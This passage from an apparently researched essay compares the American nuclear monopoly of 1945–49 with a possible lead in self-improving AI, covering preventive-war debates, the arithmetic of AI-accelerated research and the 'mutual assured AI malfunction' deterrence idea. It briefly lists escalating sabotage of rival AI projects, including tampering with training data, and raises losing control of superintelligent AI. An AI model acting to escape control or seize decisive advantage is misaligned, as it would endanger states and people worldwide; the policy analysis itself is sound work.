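The United States could try to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. According to the Defense Department study *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell, Churchill and others thought the Soviet Union was a candidate for preventive war, as Hitler's Germany had been. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but in most of what he wrote at the time, he argued for the milder policy of threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, in the hope that the threat would be enough.

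American air force planners had a military argument for striking first. They knew of no complete defence against bombers, so they thought the best protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft before they took off. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes a general as saying, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." The Soviet test made the argument more urgent. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that American superiority would never be greater, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the main American industrial centres, however many bombs the United States had by then.

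The government rejected preventive war, partly because it might not have worked. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and too few crews to assemble them, and an attack could have led the Red Army to occupy Western Europe. By the time the planners considered the arsenal large enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate. In April 1950 a National Security Council strategy review concluded that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find starting such a war morally repugnant. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech.

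American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so officials before 1949 saw less reason to hurry. A more accurate forecast might have led them to take arguments for preventive war more seriously.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An atomic bomb did not help its owner make the next one. American production rose after 1947 because of better designs and more bomb material, and the Soviet Union could follow at its own pace. AI may be different, because a capable model can help build its successor. A lead could then grow by itself, and people who want to race say that even a few months' lead could therefore be decisive.

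Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. If AI development as a whole went only ten times faster than it does now, a leader would make fifty months of ordinary progress, about the length of the American monopoly, in five months.

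AI already does part of this work. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios, but researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

A share of the code does not translate directly into speed. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest as before, research goes faster by a factor of

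1 / (1 − f)

If coding took up half of researchers' time and AI did 80 per cent of the coding, f would be 0.4 and research would go about 1.7 times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work. The formula leaves out experiments that researchers previously had no time to run, but those need chips, which are also scarce.

A lead grows only if the leader's AI speeds up research much more than the rival's does. So far the rival also has good AI, because American companies sell access to their models and Chinese companies release strong ones. The leader's advantage is whatever its unreleased models add. That advantage could become large quite suddenly if one company's systems could do nearly all of the research and nobody else's could. The company might also have a reason to keep those systems to itself.

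### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let this happen. In the standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a rival would have reason to sabotage a bid for superintelligence both because the builders might succeed and dominate everyone else, and because they might lose control of the AI.

They describe the possible attacks in order of escalation. States would begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail or bribing an insider to tamper with a model's training data. Next would come open cyberattacks on power plants or on the cooling systems of data centres, then missiles, and finally a wider conflict. A government could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but they would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage them during construction.

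They think this standoff already exists by default but needs care to stay stable. To keep it stable, states would tell one another in advance what they would attack and when, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals did not attack data centres that only served customers. They hope AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report whether a site was training a forbidden model without revealing anything else.

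Critics accept much of the logic but doubt that deterrence through threats of sabotage would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats such threats as a possible default, but adds that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better monitoring and security could make covert sabotage too difficult. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

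Rivals may already find it hard to see enough of each other's AI work, since a data centre that serves customers could also run thousands of automated researchers. If recursive self-improvement took only months, a rival might learn of it too late, or attack because of a false alarm.

The precedents are also of limited use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the wartime sabotage of Germany's nuclear work and the American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Each target had few or no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had a nuclear monopoly that the Soviet Union was trying to end, but it did not attack Soviet reactors. Soviet agents stole American secrets, but they are not known to have damaged American plants. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note, American officials seriously considered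 crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it. Cyberattacks are easier to deny than bombing raids, so governments might be more willing to sabotage AI projects, but China and the United States would each be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

### How an AI lead would differ from the monopoly

Byrnes's experience refutes the general claim that whoever gets a decisive technology first can dictate terms. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the bomb's limits might not apply to AI. The United States had to make every bomb from scarce material, while the owner of a finished model can run as many copies as its chips allow. New weapons that the model designed would still need factories, as the bomb did, but cyberattacks would not.

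AI might also be easier to use in a threat than the atomic bomb was. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, a threat can succeed if the state making it could seize what it wants or could punish a refusal with little harm to its own interests. A government that could switch off a rival's power grid and then switch it back on would come much closer to meeting the second condition than Truman did. If superintelligence could also find a way to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the rival would lose its main means of resisting. Until then, the country leading in AI would face a rival that could destroy its cities, a danger the United States did not face in the 1940s.

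Much also depends on who has the monopoly. Truman disliked the idea of using the bomb again, kept it under civilian control, and rejected a war that some of his officials wanted. The four years show how one elected government behaved with a small arsenal, but they give little idea of what Stalin would have done with the same bombs or what a company would do with a superintelligence.

Stalin's response is easier to apply to AI. He built his own bomb as fast as he could and conceded very little in negotiations in the meantime. Whoever leads in AI and hopes to bargain with that lead should expect rivals to do the same. The Americans had four years to try bargaining with theirs, and Byrnes spent the first few months waiting for the bomb to make an agreement easier.
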